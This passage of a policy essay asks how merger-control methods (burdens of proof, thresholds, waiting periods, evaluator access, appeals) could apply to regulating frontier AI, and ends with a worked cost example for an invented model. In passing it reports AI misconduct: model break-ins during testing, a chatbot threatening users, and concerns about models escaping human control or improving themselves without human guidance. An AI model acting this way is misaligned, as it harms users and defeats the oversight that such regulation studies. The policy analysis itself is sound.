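The forecast is also only the start of a theory of economic harm. Employers would have to replace workers instead of giving them better tools, those workers would have to fail to find other jobs, and the benefit of cheaper services would have to be too small to offset their losses. The panel was fairly optimistic, with 57.5% of the experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. This optimism does not rule out serious harm to particular groups of workers.

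A case against Cedar alone would be especially weak, because employers could buy a similar model from someone else. Governments can also track employment and wages and support people who lose their jobs. The argument for acting on a small probability is therefore weaker for job losses than for a biological attack, which could kill many people before anyone had time to respond.

A court would also want to know how accurate such forecasts have been. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters had also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025),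 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-level result that AI achieved in July 2025.

In the biology trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory, although they had underestimated what AI could do on a computer. They expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. These few striking examples are not a full record, but they suggest that a court could not correct expert forecasts simply by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

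A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also collected 1.7 million words of the panel's reasoning, which a judge might find more useful than the medians. The wording of questions can also cause problems. The institute revised its report after readers found an error in the framing of one question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel.

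### Can anyone estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

None of these forecasts gives the probability that AI will kill large numbers of people. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and disagree with the policy Narayanan and Kapoor draw from it.

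An insurer can check its estimates of house fires against past claims, but nobody can check whether technologies given a 1% chance of ending humanity do so 1% of the time. The problem is worst when the possible harm is enormous, because the threshold for intervention is then very low. If a disaster would be 999 times as bad as a needless halt, the threshold is a 0.1% chance of disaster. A government using that threshold would do nothing if it accepted an estimate of 0.01% and halt development if it accepted one of 1%, and it would need hundreds of comparable cases to learn which was closer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not base a ban on such an estimate alone.

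Merger authorities, like AI risk researchers, predict events that have never happened before. When the CMA reviewed Meta's purchase of Giphy, it had no past data on what an independent Giphy would do. But authorities usually have evidence about parts of the forecast, such as a company's plans or the success rate of drug trials. Researchers can gather similar evidence about AI by measuring how much models help novices, how often they attack outsiders and how often monitors stop them. Some parts of the forecast would still be guesses, but a judge could see which ones.

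Casper and colleagues say that Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to avoid committing themselves on speculative risks, but allowing Cedar's release is a decision too, just as clearing a merger is. A government can at least look for measures that are worthwhile across a wide range of estimates of the risk. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth. The audit is worth the money if the chance without it is above 0.1%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 20% can both support it.

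### How long should governments wait?

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but they may act too late if they wait for better evidence.

Whether to halt an AI model now or wait for more evidence depends on how quickly the harm could arrive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the government would learn in a year whether it is. A disaster would cost $100 billion, and halting a harmless model would cost $10 billion. Halting now then has an expected cost of $8 billion (0.8 × $10 billion). If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing the disaster within that year, waiting is better, with an expected cost of $6 billion (0.2 × 0.3 × $100 billion). If that chance is above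 40%, halting now is better.

Casper and colleagues quote a passage from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors write that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". "High evidentiary standard" is ambiguous in the same way as "convincingly" was in *Tetra Laval*. A government could act on a well-supported 10% risk if the phrase refers to the quality of the evidence, but not if it means that harm must be probable.

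Bommasani and colleagues also want more evidence. They call for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with other tools, which merger lawyers would recognise as a question about the counterfactual. They support incident reporting and monitoring, and propose a blueprint for matching policies to different conditions.

Casper and colleagues consider these proposals too vague and the existing evidence biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after nine successful launches. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would still have a 39% chance of completing nine safely.

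They compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and point out that five of the article's 17 authors had unlisted ties to companies. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, as a court does with an expert paid by one side, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

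Their more useful argument separates rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban but is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The break-ins support this argument because Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment that severe.

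Developers might object that the measures would be burdensome, or that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures, and that any stricter rules would follow because the evidence had persuaded people. The first reply is weaker for small developers, which have made fewer promises and have less money for outside assessments. The second is fair as long as somebody reads the evidence with an open mind.

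More evidence will not settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic changed the definitions of two of its risk thresholds in its August report, and Mowshowitz expects a leading developer whose model crossed a limit in a way that seemed harmless to change the limit or find a way to ignore it. Changing a poor definition may be sensible, but a company that can change its thresholds after seeing the results has a conflict of interest. Merging companies do not have this conflict because they cannot rewrite the legal test for their own deal.

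## Which parts of merger control would work for AI, and which would not?

A law could remove this conflict of interest by setting the limits itself and giving someone else the final decision, as merger law does. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), written mainly for the US government, proposes such a system. Large developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and answer to a government agency.

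### What would trigger a review?

A merger review starts from an agreement between named companies. Building an AI model involves no event as definite, because training can take months, employees may use the model long before customers do, and the developer can keep changing it after release.

Anthropic's framework would require a new safety report when a company puts a model on general release that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes earlier triggers. A passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) asks for a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. An official who reviews a model before training has nothing to test and must rely on a forecast. Waiting until release gives the official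 better evidence, but the model may already have done damage by then, as the break-ins during tests showed.

The law would also have to define which developers it covers. Anthropic's framework applies to those that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test avoids a weakness in the EU's merger thresholds, which did not cover the Grail deal because Grail had no sales.

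The computing threshold could become outdated quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. A test based on what models can do would measure the danger more directly, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Under such a test, developers might not know whether the law covered them. The Court of Justice raised the same objection to the way the Commission took up the Grail deal.

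### Waiting for permission

A merger authority makes companies wait to merge so that they keep competing during the review. But a developer that only has to delay a model's release can still run the model inside the company, where someone might steal it or employees might use it to build its successor.

Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment.

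Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, and estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the delay, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimates come from an uncertain model of AI progress, but the reasoning is sound, because a wait is useful only if it covers the activity that creates the risk.

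### Access to documents and models

Merger authorities can demand a company's internal documents, but outside experts have mostly seen AI developers' documents by invitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the published version and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

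Merger authorities also leave business secrets out of their published decisions, so the redactions are not unusual. But judges can examine an authority's confidential file, and the authority can act on what it contains. METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them.

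The June framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Amodei says this work has begun.

Internal documents would probably settle fewer cases about AI than about mergers. Doctolib's documents showed why it wanted to buy MonDocteur, but few developers intend their models to cause a disaster, so their documents are more likely to show that employees knew a safeguard was weak. An authority would have to test a model to find out what it can do.

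### How much proof to investigate, and how much to block?

Requiring less evidence to investigate than to block works at least as well for AI as for mergers, because the burden of testing a model is small compared with the harms people fear. Under the framework, an evaluator would regularly examine every covered developer, without first needing grounds for suspicion.

The framework lists four grounds on which the agency could seek a penalty or a ban:

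- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards.

Only the last requires a finding about danger, and, as in the benzene case, "significant" has no stated probability. On the other three, the agency could act without forecasting an attack. A developer that gave its evaluator two days with a model could lose the right to release further models until it allowed a proper evaluation. Inadequate evidence would therefore count against the developer, which controls most of the evidence.

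Under one optional safeguard in the framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, but only on a finding of significant risk by the developer or an evaluator the developer hired. Merger law gives no such role to a company's advisers. The framework acknowledges that developers might shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Without an arrangement like this, the safeguard could make the power to block models nearly useless.

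By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted the process for this to be well defined and to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects disputed judgement calls whatever the process.

### Conditions, deadlines and appeals

An authority can often attach conditions to a merger instead of blocking it, as the Commission did with DuPont. A developer could likewise limit a model to vetted users, refuse certain requests or monitor what the model does. Officials could relax these conditions later if the model proved safer than they feared, whereas DuPont could not easily have got back the business it had to sell.

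But someone has to check that the conditions are working, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters showed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the safeguards, so conditions imposed later have little effect.

Merger deadlines are too long for AI. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model stays among the best for six months, the CMA's eight-week first phase would take nearly a third of that time and its second phase would take the rest. Officials would have to start testing before the developer had finished the model.

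In the EU and the United States, a merger can usually go ahead if the authority has not acted by its deadline. If an AI law copied this rule, developers would gain by overwhelming a small agency with paperwork. The agency could reduce this problem by starting the review period only when it had a complete file. If the law instead treated a missed deadline as a refusal, a shortage of staff could lead to an unintended ban.

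Appeals would also have to be faster. Three's owner waited four years for its first judgment on the O2 merger, and most AI models would be obsolete after that long. One option Anthropic lists is to make the agency ask a court for any remedy, with fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. A temporary order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect developers better than an annulment years later, but judges would have to decide quickly on evidence that specialists find ambiguous.

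A developer would remain responsible after approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. American merger law is similar, since the FTC could sue over Instagram eight years after letting Facebook buy it.

### Where AI differs from a merger

Dangerous abilities can build up through updates that each look minor. Suppose the law requires a review when a release adds at least two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could make five updates that each add 1.5 points, for a total of 7.5, without triggering a review. The framework's six-monthly risk reports would show the total, though possibly months late. They might also miss some dangers from research itself. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to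 pace right now*, points out that someone could steal a company's research ideas and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model.

Some AI harms would also be permanent. Illumina could undo its acquisition of Grail by selling the company, but nobody can reverse a pandemic or recall every copy of a published model.

Some opponents of a pause say that stopping could be permanent too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring a long slump. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), another LessWrong post, says that people are unlikely to abandon such a valuable technology for very long and that the stakes of overregulation are tiny by comparison. The momentum argument has some force against a general halt, but little against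 holding back one model while investment continues.

Merger authorities have decided thousands of cases but still know little about how accurate their forecasts were. AI regulators have far fewer cases, and they also need a mature system of independent evaluation, which Anthropic concedes does not yet exist. An AI regulator could learn faster in one respect, because it can repeat a test and compare its predictions with what happens after release. But it would never see what a blocked model would have done, just as a merger authority never sees the effects of a merger it blocked.

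The CMA could stop Sabre's worldwide deal on its own, but a country that bans an AI model may still be attacked by someone using it elsewhere. A ban by the United States would do more, because many leading developers are American, but it could give foreign developers time to catch up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits in the United States would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to imitate or steal. Amodei thinks a moderate slowdown is feasible but rejects a pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. These writers disagree less about whether a short American delay is possible than about whether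 it would be enough.

### Who wants approval before release, and who objects?

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft, by requiring technical tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover the same four risks as Anthropic's framework.

OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or choose assessors. Congress could therefore remove state protections before a federal system was ready to replace them. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

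Under one form of approval, the developer presents a safety case, a structured argument that its model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must stop until it has answered their concerns. Westover opposes relying on safety cases now, because nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under strong pressure to approve models might accept weak arguments and certify dangerous ones. Westover also objects that this approach would stop development only when it was already close to danger.

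The first objection is a reason for auditors to refuse approval, if they are independent enough to do so. If no developer can yet make a good case, honest auditors applying a strict rule would refuse every model above a certain level. That would amount to a ban, and legislators should say so openly.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of each company's computing power used to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how the computing power is used. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. Nobody would have to judge individual models or prove that one was dangerous, but the cap would also hold back harmless research.

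Many companies have chosen a third approach, commitments triggered by tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, notes that people with very different expectations about AI can support such commitments, since they take effect only if a model develops one of these abilities. But the commitments depend on accurate tests, and the funder did not think testing was on track to provide them.

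Other objections concern the drafting and politics of these laws. According to an article in Lawfare, the definitions in many bills may not fit future models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and wants workable mechanisms ready before policymakers adopt a flawed one. Companies may also support rules in public and resist them elsewhere. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Fortune (2026), welcomed some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing in April, but pointed to its executives' role in a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

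### Limits that rise with safeguards

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another version of the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes (2026), *People must remain in control of the future*). A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

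OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Companies could agree not to go below a certain figure until they could show, for example, that people could still monitor what their models did.

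The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what the proposal requires today, though companies could still add figures and an outside auditor.

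Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but he thinks that as a limit it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Perplexity measures a model before that stage, so two models could have the same perplexity even if later training had made one much better at planning cyberattacks.

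A developer could stop just short of a perplexity limit and improve its model in other ways, much as the drug companies kept their purchases just below the reporting threshold. Kaplan's objections are a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested, but they do not show that shared limits are a bad idea.

### One release under three rules

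Cedar, the invented model, has a 10% chance of enabling a biological attack. Suppose allowing a harmful release would cost $5 billion (H) and blocking a harmless one would cost $500 million in lost benefits (B). The intervention threshold, B/(B + H), is 0.5/5.5, or 9.1%.

If the government has to show that harm is more likely than not, Cedar goes on sale. Balancing the harms narrowly favours blocking it, since the expected cost is $500 million for release and $450 million for a ban. Under an approval rule, the result depends on what the developer must prove. A developer that has to show that the chance of an attack is probably below 5% would fail if everyone accepts the 10% estimate.

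The results change when experts are unsure about p:

| Evidence about the chance of an attack | Harm must be more likely than not | Balance of harms | Developer must show the chance is probably below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on 7% | Release | Release | Block |
| Experts agree on 10% | Release | Block | Block |
| Equally likely to be 1% or 19% (average 10%) | Release | Block | Block |
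| 60% likely to be 1%, 40% likely to be 30% (average 12.6%) | Release | Block | Release |
| No usable estimate | Release | No answer | Block |

In the fourth row, the developer wins approval because it can truthfully say that the risk is probably only 1%. The balance of harms also takes into account the 40% chance that the risk is much higher. Putting the burden of proof on developers is therefore not always the most cautious rule. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to show that the average estimate is below 5%.

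The second and third rows have the same average, so a balance of harms gives the same result for both if officials must decide at once. But in the third row, a test might reveal which figure is right. If the chance is 1%, officials can release Cedar at an expected cost of $50 million. If it is 19%, they can block it at an expected cost of $405 million. The average of these costs is about $228 million, compared with $450 million for a ban without testing, so a reliable test is worthwhile if it costs less than about $222 million, including the cost of delay. Waiting has no benefit when experts agree on 10% and no test could change their minds.

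Officials could also require the better safeguards from the SB 1047 example. These cost $200 million and leave a 2% chance of an attack, so releasing Cedar with them has a total expected cost of $300 million. That is lower than the expected cost of either a ban or an unconditional release, so a law that offered only those two choices would do unnecessary harm.

Suppose a foreign model would enable the same attack half the time even if the government blocked Cedar. A ban would then prevent only half the harm, so H falls to $2.5 billion and the threshold rises to 16.7%. At a probability of 10%, officials should allow the release. But if the foreign model would also give people half of Cedar's benefits, B falls to $250 million and the threshold returns to 9.1%. If a developer argues that a ban is pointless because customers can get a similar model abroad, its argument also implies that those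 customers would lose less from the ban.
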